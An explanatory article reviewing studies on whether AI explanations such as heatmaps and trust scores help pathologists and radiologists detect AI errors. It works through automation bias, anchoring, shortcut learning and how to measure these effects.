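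Doctors can become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about 100 slides, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer.

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Slides answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
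| Output with explanation | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 of 100 |

In this invented example, the explanation makes the doctor more accurate, but only because the doctor accepts 88 outputs instead of 76. The doctor also accepts 12 wrong outputs instead of 8.

If the AI were right only half the time, perhaps because a shortcut it relied on failed on another hospital's slides, the same habits would lower the doctor's accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. With these acceptance rates, the explanation helps only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore show a benefit from explanations that would do harm if the AI were wrong more often.

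### What pathologists prefer

The best-known study of which explanations pathologists prefer is *The explainability paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022). According to Masaryk University's lecture slides *Explainable AI*, its questionnaire had 25 respondents: 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 trainees and 3 technicians. For the task of measuring the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for Ki-67, they saw seven examples of five kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores, typical examples of positive and negative cells, counterfactual images, and trust scores, which identify the cells where the model's confidence is lowest. They rated how intelligible, informative and valuable each one was.

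Zerbe and colleagues report from their project's survey that pathologists preferred explanations similar in style and content to those another pathologist would give. Some also misinterpreted the explanations of segmentations, the outlines that software draws around structures such as cells. Together these findings raise a concern, because an explanation that resembles a colleague's is plausible but may not reflect how the software reached its answer. Plass and colleagues warn that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

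The questionnaire tested the form of the explanations more than their content. According to Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a description of the survey's code, the team generated the heatmap with Grad-CAM. They mocked up the counterfactual images and made the other graphics in an image editor. The ratings therefore cannot show whether such explanations would help anyone notice a miscounted nucleus.

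Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, used a working model instead. All 15 pathologists in the department at University Hospital Augsburg rated five kinds of heatmap for a model that grades prostate cancer, completing 44 evaluations of 10 slides. They gave the best ratings to Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that handles several highlighted areas better. Most participants found both the AI and the explanations helpful, and the team concludes that explanations can improve acceptance. But the study measured satisfaction and acceptance, and pathologists had little opportunity to catch an error because the team had chosen slides on which the AI's grading was generally accurate.

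A good rating also may not mean that a heatmap is faithful to the model. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a paper in the journal Diagnostics that compared four heatmap methods on lymph-node images. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists' annotations, with an overlap of 0.52 (the shared area divided by the combined area), but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, was the most faithful to the model. The tissue and models differed from those in Augsburg, but the two results are consistent. Pathologists may like Grad-CAM++ because it highlights what they would have highlighted themselves.

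The Diagnostics study also found that the explanations of more accurate models tended to agree better with experts, with a correlation of 0.81. This could help a laboratory choose between models, but it doesn't show that a poor match on one slide means the answer there is wrong.

Preferences also depend on the audience. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. A hospital might reasonably use different explanations for the two groups, but satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that it helps either group catch errors.

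### How often wrong advice overturns a right judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured it in 28 pathology experts, including residents and non-physician staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others.

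| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error, with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. The AI reduced the average error, but of the 67 times participants moved across this threshold to agree with it, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

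The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, but this kind of error was impossible in most of those estimates because it can happen only when the AI is wrong and the pathologist had been right. If 140 estimates had met both conditions, for example, the error rate among them would have been 27%. However, the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some people would have changed their estimates anyway, so ordinary inconsistency may account for part of the 38 and part of the 29.

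The reliance figures come from comparing a participant's unaided estimate $I$, the AI's estimate $A$ and the final estimate $F$:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

Suppose a sample has 20% tumour cells, the pathologist first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 40%. If the pathologist settles on 32%, reliance is 12/(8 + 12), or 0.6. The final estimate is above 25%, so the laboratory may sequence a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

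*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment for anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to influence their later estimates. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the participant's own. Research on advice-taking treats a weight of about half as sensible when the advice is independent and well-intentioned, but it becomes a problem if people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Participants relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. But those who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so an explanation that only raises confidence could make automation bias worse.

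Rosbach and colleagues did not vary the explanation, so their results indicate only how large a problem an explanation would have to reduce, in one task and with an unusually unreliable AI.

### Experiments outside pathology

Few researchers evaluate explanations on the people who will use them, according to *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested chest X-ray explanations on 85 healthcare practitioners. The most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023). American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanatory heatmaps. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards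 pneumonia in older patients. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Users relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

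The main evidence of a benefit is a randomised trial in The Lancet Digital Health, which *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who would be right on 80% of scans unaided would then be right on about 88%.

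This figure compares correct, explained advice with no AI. Some of the improvement would probably have occurred without the marks, because a correct prediction is useful by itself. The figure also excludes wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the marks helped anyone reject an error. Readers rated the marked outputs as slightly more useful than plain ones, but this rating again measures satisfaction.

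In the trial, ignoring correct advice also reduced performance more than following wrong advice did. An explanation that persuades doctors to accept correct outputs can therefore prevent missed bleeds. But which error causes more mistakes depends on how often the AI is right. In 50 scans with 40 correct predictions, a reader who ignores 10% of the correct advice makes 4 mistakes, while one who follows 30% of the wrong advice makes 3. With a less accurate AI, following wrong advice at the same rate could cause more mistakes than ignoring correct advice.

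AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study suggesting that explained advice may especially benefit non-specialists, such as doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The study also warns against relying on it blindly.

Wrong AI advice can mislead specialists too. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between phases. They followed wrong recommendations more often than "the field may be comfortable admitting", according to the article. The heatmaps always came last, so practice could explain any difference between the second and third phases.

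These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. In the brain-scan trial, doctors did better with correct, marked advice than with none. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation weakens the effect of bad advice. An explanation could easily help doctors when the advice is correct but fail to protect them when it is wrong, as in the invented example of 100 slides.

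### When a heatmap can expose an error

A mark on a brain scan shows the doctor where blood should be visible if the AI is right. If the doctor sees only a harmless calcium deposit there, they can reject the AI's answer. A pathologist can check a supposed metastasis in the same way. The mark can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. It doesn't help with a bleed or metastasis that the AI missed, because the AI has no finding to mark.

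A heatmap for a mutation or for HER2 status doesn't allow this check, so the pathologist can only judge whether the map highlights a sensible place. That helps only if maps highlight odd places more often when the model is wrong. The CytoMap heatmaps, for example, strayed beyond the tumour in 85% of the wrong HER2 predictions that pathologists reviewed. How useful this is as a warning depends on how often the maps also stray when the prediction is right.

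Suppose the model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the map strays in 85 of those. If it also strays in 765 of the 900 correct cases, then 85 of the 850 stray maps accompany an error. That is 10%, the same as the error rate across all cases, so the map is useless as a warning. If it strays in only 90 of the correct cases, almost half the stray maps accompany an error, so a stray map justifies a second look. Developers could measure how often the map strays in wrong and correct cases before release, without involving doctors.

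When maps look much the same for right and wrong answers, for example because they always highlight tumour, they can only make doctors more confident. Plass and colleagues add that someone could exploit this by attributing a decision to an irrelevant feature that users find acceptable.

Trust scores flag the outputs most likely to be wrong instead of justifying the answer. For Ki-67, a pathologist could recount only the flagged nuclei. This won't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, and a model that relies on a shortcut may be very confident.

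When doctors see the AI's output may matter as much as the type of explanation it gives. HospiMedica reports that requiring users to commit to a first diagnosis before seeing the output may reduce over-reliance, and The Pathologist recommends the same sequence. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis will at least notice if the AI's answer differs. But the doctor must then read every case in full, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

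### Why one case rarely reveals a shortcut

Shortcuts are hard for a doctor to spot because they are patterns across cases, and a doctor sees one case at a time. The biased model that favoured pneumonia in older patients is an example. Older patients often do have pneumonia, so the diagnosis is plausible for any one of them. The bias appears only when someone compares many older patients with many younger ones.

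Even a visible shortcut can be hard to confirm. Suppose a model wrongly reports cancer in 10% of benign slides without pen marks and 30% of those with them. A pathologist who sees one false alarm on a marked slide, with the mark highlighted, has good reason to suspect the mark, but false alarms also occur on unmarked slides. Ten marked benign slides would produce about three false alarms. A model unaffected by the marks would produce three or more about 7% of the time, so three false alarms are weak evidence. With 100 marked benign slides, 30 false alarms would leave almost no doubt, because an unaffected model would average 10.

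Pathologists are unlikely to keep that tally while signing out cases, and several colleagues may each see only a few of the relevant slides. The laboratory can keep it by recording every disagreement between a pathologist and the software, along with the scanner, the stain batch and the final diagnosis. A heatmap on a single slide may help the laboratory decide what to count, if the shortcut is something a heatmap can highlight.

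### Do these experiments resemble routine work?

We may learn little about routine practice from vignettes and one-hour sessions. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure at work comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown, and that participants without clinical background information may have been less careful than they are at work. Doctors responsible for a real patient might check more, and over months they might also learn where a tool tends to fail.

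Routine work could equally make doctors check less. In the brain-scan trial, one prediction in five was wrong. If a tool in routine use is wrong only once in 50 cases, a doctor will see 49 explanations of correct answers for every explanation of a wrong one, and may stop looking closely.

There is little evidence from tools in use, and most of it comes from radiology. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that an AI triage protocol for bleeding in the brain improved neither radiologists' diagnostic performance nor their reporting times. The radiologists alone had outperformed the AI alone, so the AI had little to add. *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed users of an FDA-cleared tool for the same condition in a national teleradiology network. The suggested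 improvements include better localisation of the suspected bleed, as well as fewer false alarms and earlier results. In pathology, the 14 laboratories tried AI products for Zerbe and colleagues but could not use them on patients, for legal and licensing reasons.

None of this work compares the same tool with and without its explanation in routine use. A laboratory could do so by hiding the heatmap in a random half of its cases, but it would need many cases. Suppose the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and pathologists catch 60% of its errors without the heatmap and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the laboratory would need about 350 errors in each half, or roughly 35,000 cases in total, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnoses independently. Reader studies need fewer cases because they include a much higher proportion of errors than a doctor would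 normally meet, but this also makes them unlike routine work.
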